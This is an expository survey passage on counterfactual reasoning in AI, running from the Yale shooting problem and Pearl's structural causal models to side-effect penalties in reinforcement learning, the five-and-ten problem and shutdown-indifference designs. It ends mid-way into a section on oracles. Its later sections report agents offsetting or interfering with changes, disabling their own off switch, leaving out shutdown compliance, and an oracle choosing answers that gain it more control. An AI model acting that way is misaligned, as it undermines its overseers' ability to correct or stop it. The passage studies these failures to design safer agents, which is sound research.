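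For example, suppose a robot knows only that either a book or a magazine, but not both, is on the table, and then puts the book there. The new fact is consistent with the old sentence, so a method that gives up as few sentences as possible keeps both and concludes that the magazine is not on the table. That would be right if the robot had looked and seen the book, but putting a book down does not remove a magazine that was already there. Winslett's approach takes each state the world might be in and changes as few basic facts in it as possible. If the magazine was on the table, it stays, so the robot correctly concludes that both may be there.

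Working with sentences also means that logically equivalent theories can have different counterfactual consequences, as Jackson (1989) observed in *On the Semantics of Counterfactuals*. If a database lists "the gun is loaded" and "Fred is alive" separately, supposing the gun unloaded leaves Fred alive. If it contains the single sentence "the gun is loaded and Fred is alive", the program has to remove the whole sentence, and with it the information that Fred is alive.

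Winslett's method does not depend on wording, but it still does not represent the direction of causation. For Lin's suitcase, it allows both the outcome in which the lid springs open and the one in which the other latch drops.

McCarthy took a different approach. His 1986 note *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories* begins by stating that AI needed a better theory of counterfactuals than Stalnaker's and Lewis's. He had already proposed in *Cartesian Counterfactuals* (1980) that a counterfactual gets its meaning from a preferred theory of the world, not directly from the world. *Useful Counterfactuals* (Costello and McCarthy, 1999) developed this idea so that a program could learn from experiences it did not quite have. For example, a driver who overtakes on a blind hill and meets nobody can still learn from the collision that would have happened had a car been coming.

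Costello and McCarthy's simplest class, cartesian counterfactuals, applies when a theory describes each state by independent coordinates. One coordinate changes and the others keep their values. This is the closest-worlds rule with distance measured by the number of coordinates that differ, so a program can compute it easily. The answer depends on which coordinates the theory uses. Doubling a rectangle's width doubles its area if the coordinates are width and height, but halves its height if they are width and area. Costello and McCarthy accepted this dependence, holding that the truth of a counterfactual depends on a theory and that different theories are useful in different circumstances.

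### Pearl on the direction of defaults

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought default logic lacked a distinction people make all the time. *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning* (Pearl, 1987) separates rules that run from cause to expected effect, such as "fire causes smoke", from rules that run from evidence to explanation, such as "smoke is evidence of fire". Suppose children who can read are typically over seven. If Joe recites Shakespeare, we infer that he can read and is therefore probably over seven. If we hear instead that Joe's father is a professor of English, we may again infer that Joe can read, but we shouldn't conclude from this that he is probably over seven, because merely expecting him to read is not evidence for the things that usually explain why a child can read.

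Pearl therefore labelled each belief by how the reasoner reached it. A belief that rests only on causal rules can produce further expectations, but it cannot trigger an evidential rule. This blocks the anomalous model in the shooting story. The belief that Fred will stay alive is an expectation, so it cannot trigger the rule that infers an unloaded gun from a surviving victim. A witness's report that Fred survived can trigger that rule because it is evidence.

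The labels ignore how strong each rule is, and Pearl recommended checking them against probability theory. His *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) discusses the Yale shooting problem in a chapter that interprets default rules as statements of very high probability. Ronald Yager's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning via Possibility Theory* gives Pearl's version of the problem as four rules: typically, a gun that is loaded at one time is still loaded at the next; a living person stays alive; a living person shot with a loaded gun dies; and a living person shot with an unloaded gun survives.

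Suppose that each rule holds with probability 0.99. The rule that people stay alive is compatible with Fred's death, since it describes people in general, and most of them are not being shot. If the decision to shoot is independent of whether the gun came unloaded, the gun is loaded at the shot with probability 0.99, and Fred dies with probability at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The independence has to be assumed separately, because all four rules could also be true of a shooter who fires only on the rare occasions when the gun has come unloaded, and then Fred would normally survive.

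Given a report that Fred survived, the same numbers make an unloaded gun and a failed shot equally probable, since each explanation requires exactly one exception. A reasoner should consider them equally probable.

Poole's *Representing Bayesian Networks within Probabilistic Horn Abduction* explains why a Bayesian network avoids the anomalous inference. When one factor tends to make a fact true and another tends to make it false, whoever writes the network must state what happens if both are present. In the shooting story, the factors are that Fred is alive and that he is shot with a loaded gun. The network already specifies the result of that combination, so the defaults do not conflict.

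### Structural causal models

A Bayesian network gives the probability of each fact given its causes. Counterfactuals require more, and Pearl's later work used structural causal models. Such a model has three parts:

- observed variables V, such as whether the gun is loaded;
- background variables U, which stand for everything the model leaves unexplained;
- one equation for each observed variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and of background variables.

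In each equation, the variables on the right-hand side determine the one on the left. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, and is modeled by replacing that variable's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. In *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (1995), Alexander Balke and Pearl set out a three-step procedure, which Pearl later called abduction, action and prediction. The first step uses the evidence to update beliefs about the background variables, the second makes the intervention, and the third computes the result from the modified equations and the updated beliefs.

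For the shooting story, with Fred alive at the start, we can write

L1 = U1

L2 = L1 ∧ ¬U2

S = U3

A = ¬(L2 ∧ S)

Let L1 mean that the gun is loaded before the wait, L2 that it is loaded after the wait, S that someone fires it, and A that Fred is alive at the end. Let U1 mean that someone loads the gun, U2 that something unloads it during the wait, and U3 that someone decides to shoot. Suppose Fred is dead. Would he have lived if the gun had not been loaded in the first place?

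1. Abduction. Since A is false, the last equation implies that L2 and S are both true. It follows that U1 is true, U2 is false and U3 is true: someone loaded the gun, nothing unloaded it and someone decided to shoot.
2. Action. We replace the first equation with L1 = false.
3. Prediction. L2 is now false. S is still true, because U3 has not changed. A is therefore true, and Fred would have lived.

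The original question, whether Fred will die if someone shoots, starts without evidence about the outcome. Setting S to true makes Fred's survival depend on L2 alone. If the gun is loaded at the start, L2 is false only if U2 is true, and intervening on S cannot change U2. An equation now determines whether Fred survives, so his survival is no longer a default that competes with the gun's staying loaded. But the conclusion that he dies still requires an assumption of persistence, namely that U2 is false or has a low probability. If a gun comes unloaded in one wait out of a thousand, for example, Fred dies with probability 0.999.

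Evidence can still show that the gun was unloaded. If a witness reports that Fred survived the shot, the first step makes U2 true. The causal network in Darwiche and Goldszmidt's *Action Networks* likewise infers from the victim's survival that the gun was unloaded before the shot, though it does not determine when. Reiter's successor state axioms, by contrast, produced a contradiction from that report.

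The same reasoning applies to the other examples. The state of Nixon's line to the launcher is a background variable, so the line still works when we suppose that he pressed the button. The coin's result is also a background variable, so it stays the same and Lucky would have won.

### A tie that comes back

In Balke and Pearl's example, a firing squad waits for a captain's signal, and a rifleman called Bob fires if and only if the captain gives it. The prisoner dies if the captain gives the signal or Bob fires. If Bob fired and the prisoner died, we infer in the first step that the captain gave the signal. The other riflemen would therefore have killed the prisoner even if Bob had not fired.

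They then added terms for exceptions, writing them "ab" as McCarthy had. Suppose the captain signals release but the prisoner dies anyway. Exactly two explanations need only one abnormality: Bob may have had an itchy trigger finger, or the prisoner may have died of fright. If Bob had not fired, the prisoner would have lived on the first explanation and died on the second. Minimizing abnormalities therefore gives opposite answers, as it does in the shooting story. Balke and Pearl, who also minimize abnormalities to decide which states are most believable, resolve the tie by asking which exception is more likely.

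This tie is much less troubling than the original because here the evidence does leave both explanations open. The relative frequency of accidental shots and fatal frights is a fact about the world that the model doesn't include unless somebody supplies it.

### Whether experiments can check the equations

Pearl thought the structural account avoided Lewis's difficulties because it bases counterfactuals on the mechanisms that produce a world, not on an abstract similarity between worlds. The two accounts are mathematically close, however. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, matched recursive models, in which no variable causes itself through a loop, with a subclass of Lewis's structures. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) describes how David Galles and Pearl derived a similarity order from interventions,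 in which two worlds are closer when fewer local interventions are needed to turn one into the other. The equations therefore provide a criterion for selecting worlds, but someone still has to choose the variables and write the equations.

The best reply is that we can test an equation. To test the one for L2, we can load a gun, wait, open the chamber, and repeat this many times. The trials would also rule out the artificial fluent "switch-loaded", because an equation on which a gun stays switch-loaded through the wait would fail the first trial. We have no comparable test for whether peace with a failed signal is closer to our world than war, apart from asking people which counterfactuals they accept. Equations are therefore a real advance over an order that somebody chose because it gave the right answers.

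Conditional probabilities do not settle every counterfactual. Balke and Pearl, in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994), give the example of Ann and Bob, who are both absent from a party. When Ann goes to a party, Bob goes with probability 0.9, and when she stays away, he stays away with probability 0.9. The probability that Bob would have gone if Ann had depends on why he sometimes misses her parties. If unrelated things like illness keep him away, the probability is 90 per cent. If he misses her parties only when he is angry, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, his absence shows that he isn't angry, so the probability is 100 per cent.

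Even an experimenter who decided at random which parties Ann attended would get the same frequencies in both cases. Under Balke and Pearl's constraints, these frequencies limit the answer to between about 89 and 100 per cent. Assuming that Bob is never spiteful narrows it to about 89 per cent, but the trial cannot confirm this assumption about the mechanism, because nobody can observe Bob on the same evening both with and without Ann. Later theorems set more general limits on what can be learned about such models from data.

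It can also be unclear which real action an intervention represents. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* warns that using one symbol for both an operation on a model and an action in the world can hide this problem. In the shooting equations, removing the bullets leaves the decision to shoot unchanged. But a real shooter might notice the lighter gun and pick up another, and Fred would then have died. The three steps would still give the answer that he would have lived, because the model has no equation connecting the weight of the gun to what the shooter does next.

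## Experiments with penalties for side effects

Causal models and the repaired action logics help a reasoner predict what an action will leave unchanged. A further problem is to build an agent that leaves things unchanged when nobody has told it which things matter. A robot asked to carry a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, even though nobody mentioned the vase. AI researchers call such unwanted changes side effects. They have mainly proposed penalizing an agent for the difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline state that represents the world left alone.

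### Conditions in a logical planner

An early attempt used the logical planners of the time. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a user who tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The agent obeys by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. To prevent this, they defined two kinds of condition on a sentence C:

- dont-disturb(C) means that if C is true at the start, no action in the plan may make it false.
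- restore(C) means that if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

A dont-disturb condition overrides the user's orders, and the user's orders override a restore condition. An agent must therefore refuse an order to free disk space if it can do so only by destroying valuable files, but it will carry out an order even if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed.

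For the disk, the user could specify that every file must either still exist or be on backup tape. When the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex, it works out that the deletion would violate this condition unless the file is on tape. If it isn't, the planner has to copy it to tape first or free the space another way.

The method makes strong assumptions: the planner knows the starting state completely, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and the description of each action lists all its effects, which sidesteps the ramification problem. Someone also has to specify which conditions to protect, and some goals require damage. Weld and Etzioni gave the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, and noted that their conditions did not limit how many eggs the agent could break.

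### The penalty and its three baselines

Later researchers wanted agents to avoid side effects that nobody had listed. They worked mainly in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this total reward at each step:

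task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the agent walks around a vase, because breaking it would save only a little time, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
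- **Inaction from the start:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never done anything.
- **Inaction for one step:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

Weld and Etzioni's conditions also use the starting state as their reference point. The two inaction baselines are counterfactuals, which an agent with a causal model can compute by an intervention that replaces its own actions with "do nothing". Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, therefore treat choosing a baseline as a problem of counterfactual and causal reasoning. They take the centuries of literature on those subjects as a hint that the choice is harder than it looks.

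The measure of deviation matters as well. An obvious one is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But a single irreversible action brings this penalty to its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σx max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

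The actual state is s, the baseline is s′, and N is the number of possible states. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, decreases as the number of steps needed to reach x grows, and is 0 if the agent can never reach x. Each additional broken vase makes more states unreachable, which increases the penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked instead at how well the agent could still pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes action a in state s by

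Σi | Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, ∅) |

Here Qi(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The auxiliary goals can be random because an action like spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with many goals, probably including whatever the designers wanted but failed to specify.

### Saving a vase and then breaking it

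In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should take the vase off and then leave it alone.

Suppose the agent takes the vase off the belt at step 3 and loses 1 point for every step on which the world differs from the baseline. The vase would have broken without the agent, so if the baseline is inaction from the start, an intact vase counts as a difference for the rest of the episode. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt and it breaks at step 7, the world matches the baseline again, and the agent loses points only for steps 3 to 6.

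| After saving the vase, the agent | Inaction from the start | Inaction for one step |
|---|---|---|
| leaves it off the belt | 50 − 18 = 32 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| puts it back to break | 50 − 4 = 46 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

If the penalty compares the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent does best by collecting the reward and then letting the vase break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Comparing with what would have happened had the agent done nothing for just one step removes the incentive, because the agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it. Putting the vase back is a second change, so the agent loses a second point.

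Comparing the world with its starting state does not cause offsetting here, since the vase was intact at the start, but it causes a problem in another test, where the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world cannot return to its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt. This is interference, in which the agent prevents a change that has nothing to do with its task.

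Comparing an action with inaction for one step misses delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that moment. To catch the damage, the agent has to simulate two futures, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing more, and one in which it does nothing at all.

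### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues ran these tests in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares. For each version of the penalty, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best. They scored the trained agent from 0 (the behaviour the test was meant to expose) to 1 (the desired behaviour) and averaged the scores over 20 runs. The results below are for relative reachability in the form defined above.

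| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| starting state | 0 (interference) | good |
| inaction from the start | close to 1 | 0 (offsetting) |
| inaction for one step | close to 1 | good |

An agent with no penalty did well in both tests. The penalty created the bad behaviour, and adjusting its weight did not remove it. Changing the deviation measure did remove offsetting. If relative reachability ignores the number of steps needed to reach a state, saving the vase incurs no penalty to offset, because the agent could always put the vase back and so has made no state unreachable.

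In another test, the agent had to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner. The simple measure of whether the agent can return to the baseline scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary goals. The full method compares each action with doing nothing for one step and simulates what would follow. With it, the agent behaved as intended in all five gridworlds. They then changed one part of the method at a time. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone. When the baseline was inaction from the start, it saved a vase and then put it back on the belt. When it compared only the next step, without simulating further, it disabled its own off switch.

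The off switch shows how the penalty misses a delayed effect. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent will shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch. With the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments, disabling the switch at the first step is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch one step later. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, whereas it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with an actual shutdown.

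Turner and colleagues also found that as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which supports their view that very different goals depend on the same things. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that the method also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells evolve by simple rules.

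Each gridworld isolates one incentive, so these experiments are good evidence about incentives but much weaker evidence that a method is safe in general. Researchers designed the tests around failures they already knew about, and the simulations gave the agents perfect knowledge of what would happen if they did nothing. The small stories used to test the action logics had the same limitation, and in both areas someone soon thought of a new case that caused problems.

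### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to leave a house to go to a store. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose the penalty compares each action with doing nothing for one step, and simulates what would follow in each case. The agent is then penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no penalty, and the agent walks away without closing it. A measure that counts every change, for better or worse, would even penalize the agent for closing the door.

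If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Closing the door undoes an earlier action, just as putting the vase back on the belt does. Krakovna and colleagues argued that the two cases differ because the agent's task in the belt case is to keep the vase intact by taking it off the belt, whereas opening the door is only a means of getting to the store.

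They therefore recommended using inaction from the start as the baseline, with a task reward that prevents the harmful kind of offsetting. In the vase test, the agent would earn reward for as long as the vase was intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. At 2 points per step, for example, the reward for keeping the vase intact would exceed the penalty of 1 point.

Their own method rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Without a baseline, the agent interfered with the sushi in every episode. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, it avoided both interference and side effects in every test small enough to calculate the reward exactly. Agents did less well when a neural network approximated the reward. In the hardest test, they still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three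 for an agent without the reward.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gave three reasons to doubt the recommended reward. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore the side effects of the rewarded states. Many tasks have no distinct moment of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has an incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off. The paper concluded that offsetting was still unsolved.

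Lindner and colleagues suggested using a causal graph of the task. The agent would be free to undo its effects in general, but not the causal consequences of reaching the goal. The vase's survival is a consequence of reaching the goal, while the door is opened beforehand. Lin's directed rule for the suitcase was similar. However, this approach requires a way to obtain the graph, and they did not know how to extend it to tasks without a goal state.

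Timing may also matter. Naiff and Goel thought that an incentive to undo recent effects was often desirable, and might do little damage when it was not. They worried more about an agent that reverses something it did long ago, after people have made decisions that depend on it.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a reasonable default. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues gave the counterexample of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing crashes the car. If the baseline is inaction for one step, the agent could spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the car crashes in the baseline anyway. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that inaction from the start is no safer if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. They found the same fault in the simulated futures, in which an agent that jumps cannot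 control its landing.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues replied that a baseline need not be safe, because it represents what happens by default and the agent does not cause the default's bad outcomes. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot when someone else is about to break a vase, but less convincing for a driver, whose passengers depend on it to keep driving. The paper left the choice of baseline to future work. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related reference point that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. Delegating avoids the crash if a human is ready to take the wheel.

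Chance makes the baseline even harder to compute. Suppose a person walks into the room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and it should not break the vase itself on the other nine. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that the baseline has to be what this person was going to do on this occasion, rather than an average over what people do. In a structural causal model, this means keeping the background variables fixed, which is the purpose of the abduction step. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but the researchers saw no clear way to do it in the real world.

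### Work in 2025 and 2026

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, kept inaction for one step as the baseline and measured how far it can discourage rescue. Their gridworld comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen into it. The agent earns reward only for reaching a goal square. In the simplest layout with a trapped person, an agent with no penalty rescued them in 98.7 per cent of cases, but only because the vat stood on its shortest route. A side-effect penalty reduced the rate to 0.3 per cent. Breaking the vat counted as damage, but leaving the person trapped carried no penalty because they would have stayed trapped if the agent had done nothing. A further term that rewarded the agent for improving the other person's situation raised the rate to 99.8 per cent.

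The penalty measures change rather than harm. Lindner and colleagues illustrated this with a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste the plant releases. The controller would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

Other researchers have adapted the idea to agents built on language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) penalize an action based on the difference between a group of overseers' scores for it and for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. They adjust the weight of the penalty during use according to how often something goes wrong. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects by comparing an intervention that performs the action with one that does nothing. The comparison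 covers only external things named in a contract, such as ledgers, databases and messages to other people, and excludes changes the agent can easily reverse.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses no baseline. A program checks each action against a list of rules and penalizes violations, such as calling a customer outside business hours or running a destructive command. Li and Shi tested a small language model on TerminalBench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Trained with the penalty, the model averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on whether it completed the task. Both completed only about a tenth of the tasks, but the penalized model issued about three times as many productive commands, so it had not simply become passive. When Li and Shi trained on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest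 way to break no rules is to do nothing.

This approach resembles Weld and Etzioni's earlier one, in which people specify what the agent must not do. A logical planner in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) works similarly, with penalties that domain experts set on a scale such as 1 to 3. Written rules avoid both interference and offsetting as long as they do not reward either, but like Reiter's successor state axioms, they cover only the effects that somebody thought of.

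### How offsetting differs from an anomalous extension

Both papers by Krakovna and colleagues relate side effects to the frame problem, as do Lindner and colleagues. There are also personal links, since Weld and Etzioni thank Steve Hanks for discussions, and Krakovna and colleagues thank Murray Shanahan for feedback in the 2018 paper. But none of these works compares offsetting with an anomalous extension, so the parallel between the two is an inference.

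In both cases, researchers wrote a rule that favours little change, had an obvious result in mind, and found that the rule also allowed a different one. In the shooting story, the gun becomes unloaded and Fred stays alive. In the belt test, the vase breaks and the world matches its baseline. The repairs were also similar, since each new baseline worked until somebody changed the story. Hanks and McDermott's complaint about the selection criterion also applies, because researchers judge a baseline by whether it produces behaviour they already know to be right.

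Unlike the vase test, the shooting story ends in a tie, so a cautious reasoner can suspend judgement about Fred. In the vase example above, the agent scores 46 if it lets the vase break and 32 if it doesn't. The answer is definite but wrong, as in the case of Nixon and the button.

A reasoner that accepts the anomalous extension has a false belief about the gun, which better knowledge of causes corrects, but an agent that puts the vase back may have no false beliefs. It breaks the vase because it knows the vase would have broken without its intervention. Causal axioms and structural equations can let the agent work out this counterfactual, but they can't correct an objective that rewards it for making the actual outcome match. The causal graph that Lindner and colleagues proposed would help only because it changes the objective.

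The comparison is weakest on how the gap is found. Hanks and McDermott had to construct the anomalous model by hand, and users of circumscription could have worked for years without noticing it. A reinforcement learning agent tries thousands of courses of action and keeps whatever scores best, so it can find a gap that no designer suspected. An agent that learns better is more likely to find one. In the 2018 experiments, an agent trained with one version of the attainable utility penalty sometimes avoided offsetting, and Krakovna and colleagues thought this was probably because it had not finished learning.

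## Safety designs that reason about events that will not happen

A side-effect penalty usually depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Other safety designs have an agent reason from a false premise, such as that nobody will press its off switch or that nobody will read its answer. Someone has to decide which other facts stay the same under that premise. The same difficulty arises in ordinary decisions, because an agent compares several options but takes only one.

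### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. The agent is a program with access to its own source code and to the code of its "universe", a second program that pays out whatever the agent takes. Let A be the agent's choice and U its payoff. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

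(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. We would expect it to find no such proof, but if it searches for long enough, it takes the five.

The explanation uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If we can prove that a sentence P is true provided that P is provable, then we can prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

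□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets five, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the five.
3. The universe pays out five, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten. In classical logic, an "if" sentence with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so the second half of P is also true.
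5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this itself, because it has the code of both programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no mistake. The agent could also prove from the universe's code that taking the ten pays ten. Both conditionals are true, and together they imply only that the agent does not take the ten.

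The agent could instead choose the option with the higher payoff according to the first proof it finds about both payoffs. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten here, because the correct proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and if we replace the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes.

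As in the shooting problem, a formally valid derivation supports an absurd conclusion about an action. But in the shooting problem, the anomalous model is one of several consistent ones, and knowledge of what unloads a gun rules it out. Demski and Garrabrant's agent already has all the relevant facts, so another axiom about bills or payoffs would not help. The absurd conclusion follows because a false premise implies anything. We also can't look for the closest world in which the agent takes the ten, because a program that outputs 5 cannot output 10 on the same input in any possible world. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the problem rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

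### Proposed ways out

The obvious remedy is to intervene, as in a structural causal model, by setting A to 10 from outside and leaving the universe's code unchanged. The payoff is then 10, and the agent chooses correctly. This method holds fixed everything that the action does not cause.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, object that this holds too much fixed. They consider an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An intervention changes one copy's choice and leaves the other's alone, so defecting comes out better. Yet two identical programs with the same input cannot choose differently. They therefore want a theory of "logical counterfactuals", in which supposing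 that one copy cooperates implies that the other does too. They had no such theory, and asked how it should treat the same algorithm written in another programming language, or an opponent that matches the agent only 98 per cent of the time. A defender of the causal method can reply that neither copy affects the other, so supposing a change in one copy's choice should leave the other's fixed, and the code of the two programs does not settle which view is right.

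Another suggestion is that a real agent is never certain what it will do. An agent that uses conditional probabilities needs some uncertainty, since the expected payoff of an action with probability zero is zero divided by zero. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that uncertainty alone doesn't make the answers sensible. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason spuriously in the same way about the case where it does. They also imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things, so it keeps going left. The agent treats going right as evidence of damage, much as one infers from the victim's survival in the anomalous model that the gun was unloaded.

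The agent could also occasionally take every action at random and learn from the results. This works only if it cannot predict when it will do so, and even then it may learn the wrong lesson. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals once at random, it may go unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee the theft. But the interviewer would not hire an agent whose policy was to steal.

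Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show that nobody can yet say exactly what choosing between actions involves, not to predict that intelligent machines will leave ten-dollar bills on the table. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for safety. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found four arguments for such research, ranging from the claim that it has some use to the claim that nobody can align advanced AI without a precise theory of agency. The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 do not choose actions by searching for proofs about their own code, so the literal problem does not arise for them. A milder version could arise, because an agent that wrongly expects an option to turn out badly may never try it, and so never find out that it was wrong.

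### Indifference to being switched off

An agent with a goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Armstrong (2010) proposed in *Utility indifference* to remove this reason by changing how the agent values outcomes. In Armstrong's example, an AI is wired to explosives and a person holds the detonator. The detonator could, for instance, trigger a quantum measurement that almost always sets off the explosives. Armstrong adjusts the AI's utility function, the numbers it assigns to possible worlds, so that after any history the explosion is worth exactly as much as the rare outcome in which nothing happens. The AI then gains nothing by seizing the detonator.

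The counterfactual in this design changes the result of the measurement but keeps the whole history up to the measurement fixed. To apply it, someone has to sort all possible worlds by their history. Armstrong thought people were unlikely to manage this and that leaving it to the AI was potentially dangerous.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, adapted the idea to a shutdown button. The agent takes an action a, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent then acts again. Let N be the utility function for its normal task and S one that rewards shutting down. The agent's overall utility is N if nobody presses the button, and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

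f(a) = E[N | not pressed; a] − E[S | pressed; a]

E stands for the expected value. The first term gives the agent what it would have expected from its task without the press, and the second subtracts what it expects from shutting down. Suppose it expects 100 from its task and 5 from shutting down. Then f is 95, and the agent expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. If blocking the button lowers the agent's expected value by 1, it would expect 99 either way, so it leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues proved that, before the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly as if it had the utility function N and believed that nobody would press the button.

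That false premise can make the agent act as if pressing the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the premise that the button is not pressed implies that the coin landed heads, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm.

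The formula goes wrong because it conditions on the button being unpressed, which changes beliefs about the coin. Intervening on the button would instead leave the coin's chances at one half, so the arm would be worth no more than watching. Soares and colleagues suggested that some kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix this problem, but left the details to later work.

They thought a second failure was harder to repair. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take one extra minute. Leaving that feature out makes a shutdown score much lower under S, but f rises by the same amount. The agent therefore has no reason to take the extra minute and leaves the feature out, though it is still willing to shut itself down.

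The compensation also depends on the point from which the agent imagines continuing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that gives the agent the utility it would expect once it has reached the button. The agent still avoids the button if a route around it has higher expected utility. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which indifference keeps an agent open to shutdown. For example, the people in charge must stay vigilant and be able to switch off any sub-agents, no matter how the agent behaved earlier. These conditions assume that the machinery problem does not arise. All these designs also need a utility function that a designer can read and edit, and a language model trained on text and feedback does not contain one in that form.

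### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. It can still affect the world because people act on its answers. If its reward depends on accuracy, it may choose a self-fulfilling answer, or one that persuades readers to give the oracle more control.

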